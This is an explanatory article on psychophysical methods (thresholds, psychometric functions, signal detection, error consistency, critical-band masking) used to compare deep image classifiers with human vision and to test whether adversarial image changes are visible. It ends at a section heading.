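# Psychophysical methods for studying deep network vision and for testing whether adversarial image changes are imperceptible

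## What does psychophysics measure, and how can it be applied to a network?

Psychophysics measures how an observer's responses depend on controlled changes in a physical stimulus, such as the contrast of a picture or the weight of a held object. Psychologists developed it in the nineteenth century to study human sensation. Researchers now also apply it to deep neural networks, the programs behind most automatic image recognition. In some experiments the network is the observer, and researchers degrade an image step by step, or feed the network only part of it, and record how the output changes. In others the observers are people, and researchers test whether they can see adversarial changes, the small alterations that make a network mislabel an image.

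The German physicist Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics with his *Elemente der Psychophysik* of 1860. Nobody can measure a sensation directly, but according to Wozniak (1999), in *Introduction to Elemente der Psychophysik*, Fechner realised on 22 October 1850 that he could measure an increase in sensation by the increase in physical energy needed to produce it. He set the zero of his scale at the threshold, the stimulus intensity below which there is no sensation. His unit was the just noticeable difference (JND), the smallest change from a reference stimulus that an observer reliably notices, which Ernst Weber had already studied with lifted weights. Weber's JND grew with the starting level, so someone who just notices 2 grams added to 100 will need about 4 grams added to 200. Fechner assumed that every JND feels equally large and derived a law under which sensation grows with the logarithm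 of intensity.

The threshold and the JND are more useful than the logarithmic law in work on image networks. The law has attracted interest in research on language models, where *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) proposes psychophysics as a general way to study how a network represents any continuous quantity.

### Thresholds and the psychometric function

In practice a threshold has no sharp edge. If an experimenter shows the same faint pattern to the same person fifty times, she will report it on some trials and miss it on others. So the experimenter picks several stimulus strengths, runs a block of trials at each, and plots the proportion of correct (or "yes") responses against strength. The curve through those points is the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, use a general form that, in plain letters, reads:

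P(x) = g + (1 − g − l)F(x)

Here x is the stimulus strength and P(x) the probability of a correct response. F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and describes the sensory process under study. The other two terms account for errors and successes unrelated to the stimulus. The guess rate g sets the curve's minimum. An observer who sees nothing still scores 50% when there are two possible answers and 6.25% when there are sixteen. In a yes/no task, g is how often the observer says yes when nothing is there. The lapse rate l lowers the curve's maximum, because people blink or press the wrong button even when the stimulus is obvious.

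If there are two possible answers and the observer lapses on 2% of trials, her curve rises from 50% to 98% correct, and at the halfway point of F she scores 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 74%. This is why experimenters with a two-choice task often define the threshold as the strength that gives about 75% correct. The level is a convention, so thresholds from two studies are comparable only if both used the same level. The same procedure gives a JND when x is the size of a change from a reference image. When x measures damage to an image, such as blur or noise, the curve falls as x increases.

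Wichmann and Hill show that the choice of whether to fix the lapse rate, l, at zero can strongly affect the fitted slope. In their example, an observer has done six blocks of a two-choice detection task and has made no mistake at the highest contrast, with one trial still to go. On that trial she blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. If the experimenter has fixed l at zero, the slope of the fitted curve falls from 1.045 to 0.560, because a curve with a ceiling of 100% can only account for the miss by becoming shallower. If l may take a small positive value (Wichmann and Hill allow up to 0.06), the slope hardly changes (1.062).

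### Detecting a change and identifying an object

A threshold is specific to a task. Detection means noticing that something is present or has changed, and identification means saying what it is. These tasks usually have different thresholds. For example, a person can notice a shape in the fog well before she can tell that it is a lorry.

The gap can be very wide for altered photographs. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) chose alterations that people could notice but that left the object recognisable to anyone with time to look. A viewer can detect such an alteration and still call the cat a cat, so an experiment in which people only answer "cat or dog?" cannot establish whether they saw it.

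### Separating sensitivity from bias

The simplest way to test detection is a yes/no task. On each trial, the experimenter shows one image, either altered or unaltered, and asks whether it is altered. The hit rate is the share of altered images that the observer calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that the observer calls altered. The hit rate alone is nearly useless as a measure of detection, because an observer who says yes on every trial scores 100%.

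Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out the standard way of combining the two rates. Signal detection theory assumes that each image produces some internal reading in the observer (how odd the picture looks, say) and that she answers yes whenever the reading exceeds a criterion of her own choosing. Readings vary from trial to trial, so those from unaltered images form one bell curve and those from altered images form another, shifted upwards if the alteration has any effect on her. A cautious observer sets a high criterion and a trigger-happy one sets it low, which moves hits and false alarms up or down together. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

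d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means the observer cannot tell the two kinds of image apart.

An observer with 70% hits and 30% false alarms has a d' of about 1.05, since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.30) is −0.524. A second observer has 90% hits but also 59% false alarms, which gives the same d'. He has more hits only because he says yes more readily.

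Percentage correct can also hide differences in sensitivity. In a worked example from the University of Birmingham, doctors and an automated system read the same kind of medical case, and both are right 80% of the time. The doctors have 80% hits and 20% false alarms, which gives a d' of 1.68. The system has 98% hits and 38% false alarms, which gives a d' of 2.36. The system distinguishes the two kinds of case better, but its criterion is set too low, so its percentage correct is no higher than the doctors'.

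A two-alternative forced-choice task does not require a criterion. Each trial presents an altered and an unaltered image, and the observer must pick the altered one. She compares her readings of the two images and picks the image with the larger reading. The difference between the readings averages d', and because both readings vary, its standard deviation is √2 instead of 1. The expected proportion correct is therefore Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The observer with a d' of 1.05, who was right on 70% of trials in the yes/no task, should be right on Φ(0.74), or about 77%, of trials here. By the same formula, the customary 75% threshold corresponds to a d' of about 0.95.

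These calculations assume that both bell curves are normal and equally wide. If that assumption fails, d' varies with the observer's bias. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that the assumption cannot be tested with yes/no data and that the equal widths are often doubtful. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% cause a separate problem because they make z infinite. One remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to each trial total, before computing the rates.

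Vision researchers also use "forced choice" for a different design, in which observers see one image and choose between two labels. Elsayed and colleagues used this design, as did Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) in *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, who generated pictures part-way between a duck and a rabbit and asked observers which animal they saw. A bias toward answering "rabbit" shifts the results much as a bias toward answering "yes" would in a yes/no task. Hu and colleagues measure that shift on purpose, as the mixture at which an observer answers "rabbit" half the time.

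### Class scores and adversarial changes

A deep neural network is a very large collection of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, which training sets from labelled examples. An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and computes one raw number, a logit, for each category it has learned. Many of the networks in this field learned the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The softmax function then turns the logits a₁, a₂, … into class scores:

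score for category k = exp(aₖ) / (exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + …)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox become scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The scores are all positive and add up to 1, and the network's answer is the highest-scoring category. The fixed sum matters for experiments because the score for "cat" can fall either when the evidence for a cat weakens or when another category's logit rises. Even for a picture of pure noise, the scores for the object categories add up to 1 unless the designers have included a category for "none of these".

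An adversarial change is an alteration to an image designed to make a network give a wrong answer. To produce one, Elsayed and colleagues picked a wrong target category and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the network's score for it, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. They stress that a change can be adversarial whether it is invisible or obvious. Only an experiment with people can show whether a particular change is visible.

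The limit on size, the budget or epsilon, is usually a pixel norm. If δ lists the change to every colour value in the image, the two common norms are:

- the 2-norm, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), which adds up change over the whole image
- the infinity-norm, the largest single |δᵢ|, which ignores how many values changed

Digital images normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. An infinity-norm budget of 8/255 therefore allows each red, green and blue value to change by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. Elsayed and colleagues used a budget of 32/255 in their main condition.

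The two norms can rank two image changes in opposite orders. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, moving every value by 8/255 gives an infinity-norm of 0.03 and a 2-norm of about 12. Turning a single black pixel white gives an infinity-norm of 1, about thirty times the 8/255 budget, but a 2-norm of only 1.7. Both norms are calculated from pixel values alone, so neither measures what people see.

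Adversarial training means training a network on adversarially changed images, with their correct labels, so that its answers resist such changes.

### Treating a network as the observer

A researcher can run a psychophysical experiment on a classifier by using its answer or class score in place of an observer's response. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, and the researcher doesn't need to know anything about the network's internals. The usual methods for making adversarial images, by contrast, require access to the network's weights.

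*PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) describes software built on this basis. For each category, the software first searches for the picture that gets the highest score for the correct answer. It then applies a transformation such as blur or rotation at a set strength and checks whether the correct category still scores highest. The share of categories for which it does is one point on the curve, and repeating the step at other strengths gives the other points. Because the software starts from the network's best picture, the transformation can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. The drawbacks are that the curve describes the network at its best and that two networks may start from different pictures.

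Comparing networks with people also requires matching the task. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) gave both the same sixteen categories to choose from. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise meant to minimize feedback processing in the brain, because the networks had no feedback connections. The match was still imperfect, since people failed to click on any category in 1.2% of trials, which a classifier cannot do. Classic signal detection theory covers only two kinds of stimulus, so Geirhos and colleagues looked for bias by checking how evenly each observer spread its answers over the sixteen categories.

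Models that produce text can do a yes/no task in words. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) asked such models whether they could detect a pattern, varying both the contrast and the wording of the question, and fitted psychometric functions to the share of "yes" answers. A threshold computed from yes answers alone has the same bias problem as in human experiments, because a wording that encourages "yes" would lower the threshold without any gain in sensitivity. The paper also fitted each wording separately, which at least shows how much the result depends on the question.

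Applying psychophysical methods to a network does not require assuming that it works like a human visual system. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) treated that as a separate question in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioral Models of Human Visual Perception?* and concluded that networks were promising but not yet adequate models of human object recognition.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A person shown the same faint image fifty times gives a mixture of answers, and the psychometric function describes that mixture. A standard classifier gives the same answer every time, so its curve for a single image is a step. If noise is added to the image, for example, the classifier is correct up to some noise level and wrong beyond it, although real networks can flip back and forth. A smooth curve appears only when the researcher averages over many images, because the classifier fails at different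 noise levels for different images. The height of the curve at a given noise level is then the share of images still classified correctly.

A shallow slope therefore reflects variability inside the observer when one person judges one stimulus, but for a network it reflects how much the images differ in difficulty. Similarly, the error bars that Geirhos and colleagues drew for people show differences between individuals, while those for each network show the range over seven runs with different sets of images.

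Hu and colleagues tried to supply the missing variability. For each picture, they took a classifier's score for "rabbit" relative to "duck" and used it as the probability of answering "rabbit". One random answer per picture made one simulated participant, and they created as many simulated participants as there were human ones. The fitted curves were generally steeper for classifiers than for people, and Hu and colleagues suggest differences in internal noise, decision strategy or human fatigue as possible reasons. But the experimenters added the simulated participants' randomness, and its size depended entirely on the class scores.

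That would be harmless if class scores were calibrated confidences, meaning that the network was right on 70% of the images with a score of 0.7. Softmax doesn't guarantee this. Doubling the logits in the earlier example to 4, 2 and 0 raises the score for "cat" from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the ranking of the categories. A network with doubled logits would get the same images right, but with two categories its simulated participants would produce a steeper curve. A drop in one network's score as its image degrades is still informative about that network. However, comparing a network's score of 0.7 with a person's 70% accuracy, or with another network's score of 0.7, requires checking calibration first.

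## How do networks and people compare as an image gets harder to see?

Experiments that give networks and people the same task mostly avoid the calibration problem, because they measure only whether the top answer is right, not the class score. On that measure, people recognised noisy and distorted pictures far better than networks did in 2017, but by 2025 the best networks matched or beat people. Networks still tend to fail on different pictures than people do, and they are sensitive to a wider range of detail.

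### Curves instead of a single accuracy figure

RichardWebster and colleagues tested five ImageNet-trained networks with PsyPhy, their software that starts from each network's highest-scoring picture of a category. They altered photographs by changing blur, speckled noise, occlusion, brightness, contrast or sharpness in 200 steps, which were smaller near the original. Across 1,000 categories, each kind of alteration produced about 201,000 images per network. Because an object in a photograph can't be rotated, they used computer renderings of 40 three-dimensional objects to test rotation and size.

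RichardWebster and colleagues call the result an item-response curve. It is used like a psychometric function and gives thresholds in the same way, but they smoothed the points with a sliding average instead of fitting a formula.

A single accuracy figure hides most of how performance changes as an image gets harder to see. Suppose one network scores 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% at five increasing levels of blur, and another scores 74%, 66%, 58%, 50% and 42%. Both average 58%, but the first is reliable up to the third level and mostly fails beyond it, while the second is below 75% even at the first level.

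When the software shrank objects to 20% of their original size, every network's accuracy fell to about 60% or less in a task where guessing gives 50%, although the object's structure was still clearly visible. Classification accuracy dropped quickly as contrast rose above normal but held up as contrast fell, until the objects had almost faded away, a difference that an average over all contrast changes would have hidden.

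The curves also depend on the task. The 60% figure comes from a matching task, in which the software picks whichever of two unaltered pictures produces activity in the network's last feature layer more similar to that produced by an altered picture. This version does require access to the network's internals. The networks performed well on rotated objects in the matching task, but in ordinary classification among 1,000 categories their accuracy fell below 20% at some angles.

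To give one network some of the trial-to-trial variability that people have, RichardWebster and colleagues also switched off a random half of the units in two of its layers. They repeated the test with five different random choices of units. Most of the curves kept their overall shape, although the largest gap between two runs was 16.5 percentage points.

The comparison with people rests on much less data. The 24 participants saw each picture for 50 milliseconds and did only five trials per alteration, all at one strength, so there is no human curve to compare with the networks' curves. People did better than the networks in most of the eleven experiments, but worse with lowered contrast and raised brightness. The classification results are hard to compare, though, because people chose among three categories and the networks among 1,000, giving guessing rates of 33% and 0.1%.

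### The first distortion experiments

In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on the same sixteen categories and measured how the accuracy of both changed as the images got harder to see. Only three to five people took part in each experiment, but each did at least 1,280 trials, for a total of 39,680. The networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, all standard designs at the time.

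Removing colour hardly mattered. People lost 1.9 percentage points and the networks 4.8 on average. Lowering the contrast split the networks: AlexNet and GoogLeNet declined faster than people, whereas VGG-16 kept up and still scored 17.5% at 1% contrast, where people were down to the guessing rate of 6.25%. The large gap appeared when Geirhos and colleagues added random noise to the pixels:

| Observer | Correct without noise | Correct at noise width 0.1 |
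|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

The same data also show thresholds, the amounts of noise at which accuracy falls to a given level. People's accuracy fell to about 46% at a noise width of 0.35, while the networks reached that level at widths between 0.06 and 0.10, so people tolerated between 3.5 and 6 times as much noise. The result was similar for eidolons, a type of distortion meant to resemble what people see at the edge of vision. At one intermediate strength, people scored 75.3% and the networks averaged 38.3%.

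The networks' errors were also concentrated in a few categories. At a noise width of 0.35, AlexNet labeled 92% of the images "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 labeled 62.5% "dog". People's answers remained spread over the sixteen categories. Geirhos and colleagues conjecture that the networks may treat noise as part of the object's surface, whereas people see it as a layer in front of the object. A simpler factor is that the networks had not been trained on such noise.

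### Larger training sets and different mistakes

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks and 90 people on seventeen sets of altered images. The people completed 85,120 trials in total. Twelve sets used the earlier kinds of distortion, such as noise, blur and rotation, and the other five included sketches and silhouettes. The best networks now matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most sets.

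The size of the training set made the biggest difference. Networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did much better than those trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million, even when their design was older. People again saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, and the paper acknowledges that they might have scored higher with more time.

Equal accuracy does not mean that two observers behave alike. If each gets 80% of the images right, they may fail on the same fifth of them or on different fifths. The 2021 experiment could distinguish these cases because several people saw exactly the same images, whereas in 2017 each person had seen a different selection. Its measure is error consistency:

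κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, two observers with 80% accuracy would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

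Measured by error consistency, people agreed with each other far more than with networks, and most networks agreed closely with other networks. On twelve of the seventeen image sets, the more accurate networks' errors were no more like people's. On the other five, which included sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its error consistency with people, and a few networks trained on very large datasets came close to the human level on sketches.

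The same measure can be used to test what makes networks alike. RichardWebster and colleagues saw similar trends in all five of their networks and concluded that training data matters more than design. The 2021 results partly support this conclusion. On edge drawings, two different designs trained on the same photographs (ResNet-50 and VGG-16) had a κ of 0.68, while two copies of ResNet-50, one of them trained on photographs repainted in the style of paintings, had a κ of only 0.10. On silhouettes, however, κ was 0.71 for the two designs and 0.67 for the two copies, and the three networks in the 2017 study differed considerably in how much noise they could tolerate.

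A newer comparison, *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), found the same gap in errors. People agreed with each other more than with almost all the networks it tested. Their accuracy also varied less from one kind of distortion to another than the networks' did.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026) and *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) both reanalyse about 83,000 human trials from a dataset that Geirhos and others published in 2018, and neither tests new observers. They may reveal new patterns in the existing data, but they are not independent replications of the experiments.

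### LAION-C and distortions that are rare on the web

A good score on noisy or blurred images became harder to interpret once networks began to train on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, because those collections already contain noise and blur. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that a network is unlikely to have met:

- mosaic, which rebuilds the picture from small photographs of matching colour
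- glitched, which shifts regions sideways and offsets the colours
- vertical lines, which redraws the picture in short strokes
- geometric shapes, which covers it with squares, circles and stars
- stickers, which covers it with small patches of other photographs
- luminance checkerboard, which brightens and darkens alternate squares

Nineteen students took part in a darkened booth, with a chin rest to keep their distance from the screen constant. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, and then had two seconds to choose one of sixteen categories. Together they did 11,400 trials. Averaged over five strengths of each distortion, the share of correct answers was:

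| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

The strongest networks match people in accuracy. The best single network scored 67.5% overall, against 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best human scores. Each participant apparently saw only two of the six distortions, so the 55.2% combines several people's results. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 54.1% and 50.2%, but these scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

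The networks' lead comes almost entirely from the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the picture. On the other three, the best person and the best network are within five points of each other. The shapes and stickers hide 62% to 93% of the object, and Li and colleagues think that networks recognise some of these pictures from the remaining background. If so, the higher score reflects a different strategy, not better perception of the object. Milder covering can reduce people's accuracy less. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 online participants recognised 93% of intact objects and 85% to 87% of partly covered ones.

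Li and colleagues also checked whether the distortions had destroyed the information in the pictures. After extra training on the distortions, one network's accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. The distorted pictures therefore still contain a lot of information that people don't use, and a network can improve by using it without becoming more like a person.

Error consistency (κ) between people and networks ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the paper's main text, or from 0.15 to 0.45 according to its appendix. Li and colleagues take this to mean that newer networks have become more accurate but not more human-like. The evidence for that is weaker than in the 2021 experiment because each participant saw different images. There is therefore no measure of how consistent two people's errors are with each other, so we can't tell how far a κ of 0.4 falls short of the human level.

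### Critical-band masking

A low κ means that two observers make different errors, but it doesn't identify what each relies on. Experimenters use critical-band masking to find part of the answer, which is the scale of detail an observer needs. Any image is a mixture of spatial frequencies, measured in cycles per image (the number of light-dark alternations across its width). Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies make up sharp edges and fine texture. Experimenters add noise in one band of frequencies at a time, and if recognition suffers, the observer was relying on that band.

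Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested 14 people and 76 networks on grey, low-contrast photographs from sixteen categories. They added noise from one of seven frequency bands, centred on frequencies from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. Each band was one octave wide, so its highest frequency was twice its lowest. For each band, they found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%, and they fitted a bell curve to these seven thresholds.

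That curve describes the observer's channel, the range of frequencies in which noise impairs the observer's performance. The channel's bandwidth is the curve's full width at half its maximum height. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of σ octaves, the bandwidth is 2σ√(ln 4), or about 2.35σ octaves.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as in earlier experiments with letters and striped patterns. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves, for a vision transformer, to 5.98, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. An octave is a doubling of frequency, so noise impaired people's performance over a twofold range of frequencies and the networks' performance over ranges from about fivefold to more than sixtyfold. Subramanian and colleagues describe the networks' channels as two to four times as wide as the human one, although the widest is almost six times as wide.

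The exact width of the human channel is somewhat uncertain. The bands are an octave apart, so only two or three of the seven points determine the width of a one-octave curve. Participants also worked online, on their own screens and with unlimited time. But all 76 networks had channels more than twice as wide as the human one, and coarse sampling is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent gap.

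Subramanian and colleagues tested whether a network's bandwidth is related to its adversarial robustness. They attacked each of 76 networks with an infinity-norm budget of 0.1, about 25/255, and measured how often it still gave the right answer. Across all 76 networks, bandwidth had no significant relation to this accuracy. Among the adversarially trained networks, however, the channel's bandwidth, centre and peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy. In this group, the more robust networks had wider channels, which made them less like people.

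Those networks are all versions of ResNet-50, trained against attacks at about ten different strengths. With so few networks and three predictors, 66% is less impressive than it seems. It is also unclear whether a wide channel helps a network resist attacks or is a by-product of the training. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrower channels might make networks more robust, partly because networks with narrower channels tend to classify objects by shape, as people do. They may be right, but the adversarial results, if anything, suggest the opposite.

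In 2021 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, the more strongly a network had trained against adversarial changes, the worse it coped with random damage to the image. The wider channels fit this finding, since noise is one kind of random damage and a network with a wide channel is vulnerable to it at more frequencies. Turning the picture by 90 degrees also cut such a network's accuracy by 50%.

### Would matching behaviour show a shared mechanism?

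Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that even if a future network had the same curves as people and made the same errors, it would not necessarily see as people do. The claim that networks are the best models of human vision rests largely on how well they predict people's errors and brain responses for large collections of images, but these collections do not isolate the features behind a good prediction. In ordinary photographs, for example, shape and texture are correlated, so a network that relies on texture can predict the answers of people who rely on shape.

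Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test models on experiments that vary a chosen feature to test a hypothesis. They argue that networks account for almost none of psychologists' findings from such experiments.

The worry about texture is justified. When photographs are altered to give a cat the skin of an elephant, people classify them by shape about 99% of the time. Most of the networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested did so only 10% to 20% of the time, and their scores on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this.

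Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish between a network as a statistical tool and a network as a computational model of human vision. They regard networks as highly valuable tools, but not yet as adequate models of human behaviour in rapid object recognition, though better networks could change that verdict. They also argue that a model can be good in some respects and poor in others, so its quality depends on what the researcher wants from it.

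The two positions disagree less than they seem to, because behavioural tests are better at ruling out a shared mechanism than at confirming one. If a network's errors overlap with people's much less than people's errors overlap with each other's, the network is not doing what people do. Close agreement is weaker evidence, since different processes can produce the same answers. It is stronger evidence when rival explanations predict different answers for the images, as with images built to make two models disagree. Critical-band masking and the cat with elephant skin partly provide the controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues ask for, and most networks still differ clearly from people on both.

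## How does a network's score depend on the size, position and number of image parts?

Critical-band masking shows what scale of detail a network relies on, but not which parts of a picture it uses or whether their location matters. To find out, researchers can cut a piece out of a picture, show the network only that piece, and vary its size, position and number of copies. A network's score changes with all three. However, the most dramatic figures compare very small scores, and part of the effect of adding copies comes from how the experimenters added them. Better-controlled experiments also find that position matters, but in most of them, changing the position changes the network's answer for only a minority of images.

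### Single patches on a black canvas

In *Out of the Black Box*, Ouarti and Carmona (2018) applied what they called psychophysics to eight networks. Five classify whole pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The other three are versions of Fast-RCNN that find objects in a scene from the 20 categories of Pascal VOC, a smaller photograph collection.

For each network, Ouarti and Carmona chose 20 categories and took four grayscale pictures of each from the internet. They resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels (600 by 600 for Fast-RCNN) and cut it into non-overlapping squares of four sizes. They ran every square through the network and kept the one with the highest score for the right category. In the later experiments, each patch was 56 pixels wide (150 for Fast-RCNN), a sixteenth of the picture's area. Each was selected from 64 candidates of that size, 16 per picture, so the patches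 are not typical object parts. Ouarti and Carmona say that most of the patches are hard for people to recognise, but they apparently did not test this with anyone.

They then pasted each patch onto a black canvas, moved it around, and finally added copies of it. They describe the results as four properties:

- **Local:** different regions of an image get different scores, and the score depends on the size of the region.
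- **Spatial:** the score for a patch depends on where it is in the image.
- **Cumulative:** repeating a patch can raise or lower the score.
- **Activation-inhibition:** whether another copy raises or lowers the score depends on where it goes, and the scores for a single patch at each position do not predict which it will be.

The evidence for the local property is that larger patches scored higher on average. This is expected, since a larger patch contains more of the object, but the small patches may have scored lower partly because they were magnified more. Ouarti and Carmona enlarged each patch to fill the network's whole input, which magnifies a 37-pixel patch about six times and a 112-pixel patch only twice.

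For the spatial property, they made a dense map of one patch, part of a cat, which Fast-RCNN-VGG16 had scored at 99% when it filled the input. At its original size on the black canvas, the same patch scored between about 0.6 and 0.00015 depending on its position, and the highest score was 3,769 times the lowest. A dense map takes a long time to compute, so for the other patches and networks they used only 16 positions that did not overlap. Averaged over categories, the results were as follows (the last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio):

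| Network | Best score | Worst score | Ratio | ln(ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vgg-f | 0.0003 | 0.00002 | 20 | 3.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.0017 | 0.00003 | 60 | 4.1 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0034 | 0.00002 | 162 | 5.1 |
| VGG-19 | 0.0023 | 0.00001 | 209 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.0115 | 0.000005 | 2,263 | 7.7 |
| Fast-RCNN-CaffeNet | 0.0047 | 0.00003 | 157 | 5.1 |
| Fast-RCNN-VGG16 | 0.0007 | 0.000001 | 572 | 6.3 |
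| Fast-RCNN-VGGM12 | 0.0005 | 0.0000004 | 1,237 | 7.1 |

### Ratios of very small scores

Even the best scores in the table are very low. An even spread over 1,000 categories would give each one a score of 0.001, and Vgg-f's average best score is less than a third of that. For the Fast-RCNN networks, an even spread over 20 categories would give each one 0.05, and their best scores are all at most a tenth of that. So even in its best position, a typical patch was far from determining the network's answer, and the large ratios are between negligible scores.

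The cat patch, which peaked at 0.6, is therefore not representative of the other patches. If it had scored 0.6 at one of the 16 standard positions, it alone would have raised Fast-RCNN-VGG16's average over 20 categories to at least 0.03, but the reported average is 0.0007. Either the peak fell between the standard positions or the dense map used a patch from outside the main set.

It helps to convert the ratios into logits, the raw outputs that softmax turns into scores. Let a₁ and a₂ be the category's logits at the best and worst positions, and let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of exponentials that softmax divides by. Then:

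ratio of scores = exp(a₁ − a₂) × S₂/S₁

If the sum is the same at both positions, ResNet-152's ratio of 2,263 corresponds to a logit difference of ln(2,263), or about 7.7. If the sum is ten times larger at the worst position because other categories' logits have risen, the difference is about 5.4. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which case applies.

A difference of 7.7 is still large enough to move the score from 50% to 99.95% between two otherwise tied categories. But it probably overstates the typical effect, because a few extreme categories can dominate an average of ratios. Ouarti and Carmona report a ratio of 10,000 for mopeds in ResNet-152. If the 2,263 is a simple average over 20 categories, mopeds alone contribute 500 of it.

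Ouarti and Carmona suggest ranking networks by this ratio, with an ideal value of 1 for a network that ignores position. This would be misleading, because doubling a network's logits would leave its answers unchanged but square the ratio (from 20 to 400 for Vgg-f), if the softmax sum does not vary with position. The ratio also mostly rises with accuracy among the five ImageNet networks. ResNet-152 has the lowest error rate (23%) and the highest ratio, and Vgg-f has the highest error rate (41.1%) and the lowest ratio. More accurate networks may be more sensitive to position, or they may just produce larger logits.

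Ouarti and Carmona also note that every ratio was above 1. But a maximum divided by a minimum can't be below 1, and the ratio can't shrink as the experimenter tries more positions.

### Adding copies

In the cumulative experiment, Ouarti and Carmona divided the canvas into 16 squares and placed the patch in the best one. They then added copies in other squares, one at a time, for as long as each addition raised the score. The gain is the final score divided by the score with one copy. They also ran a second version, adding copies only where they lowered the score. The gain was above 1 in the first version and below 1 in the second for every network and category they tested.

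The procedure almost guarantees this result because it only accepts a copy that raises the score. The final score can't be lower than the first, and the gain would be exactly 1 only if a second copy failed to help in all 15 remaining squares. If a copy in each square were equally likely to raise or lower the score, independently of the others, the chance of that would be 1 in 2¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. A patch of meaningless noise might therefore also produce gains above 1, so the size of the gain would be informative only in comparison with the gain for such a patch.

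The activation-inhibition property is more interesting, because it implies that copies affect each other. A direct test would need four images: an empty canvas, a copy at position A, a copy at position B, and copies at both. If L is the category's logit, then:

interaction = L(A and B) − L(A) − L(B) + L(empty)

The interaction is zero if the two copies' contributions add. Ouarti and Carmona measured only scores, which also depend on the other categories' logits.

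### Better controls

A small patch surrounded by black is unlike almost anything in the training photographs, and networks are unusually sensitive to position in such images. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel shift changed a network's top answer. The answer changed for 6% or 14% of images, depending on the published version of ResNet-50, when they cropped a photograph in the usual way and moved the crop by one pixel. It changed for 20% or 29% when they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels and moved it on a black canvas.

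Picture size seems to account for much of the effect of position. A one-pixel change altered about 10% of answers when pictures were embedded at close to the full input size, compared with about 30% for the more modern networks when pictures were near 100 pixels. Most of Ouarti and Carmona's ImageNet patches were only 56 pixels wide, so the large position effects they found may be a poor guide to how the networks treat ordinary photographs.

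Several controls would make the patch experiments easier to interpret:

- Noise patches with the same brightness and contrast would show how much the score changes when anything at all appears at a given position. Ouarti and Carmona compared their patches with noise only in an attack that they built on the four properties.
- Textured or natural backgrounds would make the images more like the training photographs and remove the sharp border with black.
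- Copies at random positions would show the average effect of a copy, without selecting the positions where it helps.
- Recording all the logits, and whether the category becomes the top answer, would separate changes in the category's own evidence from changes in its competitors'.

### Why position matters in a convolutional network

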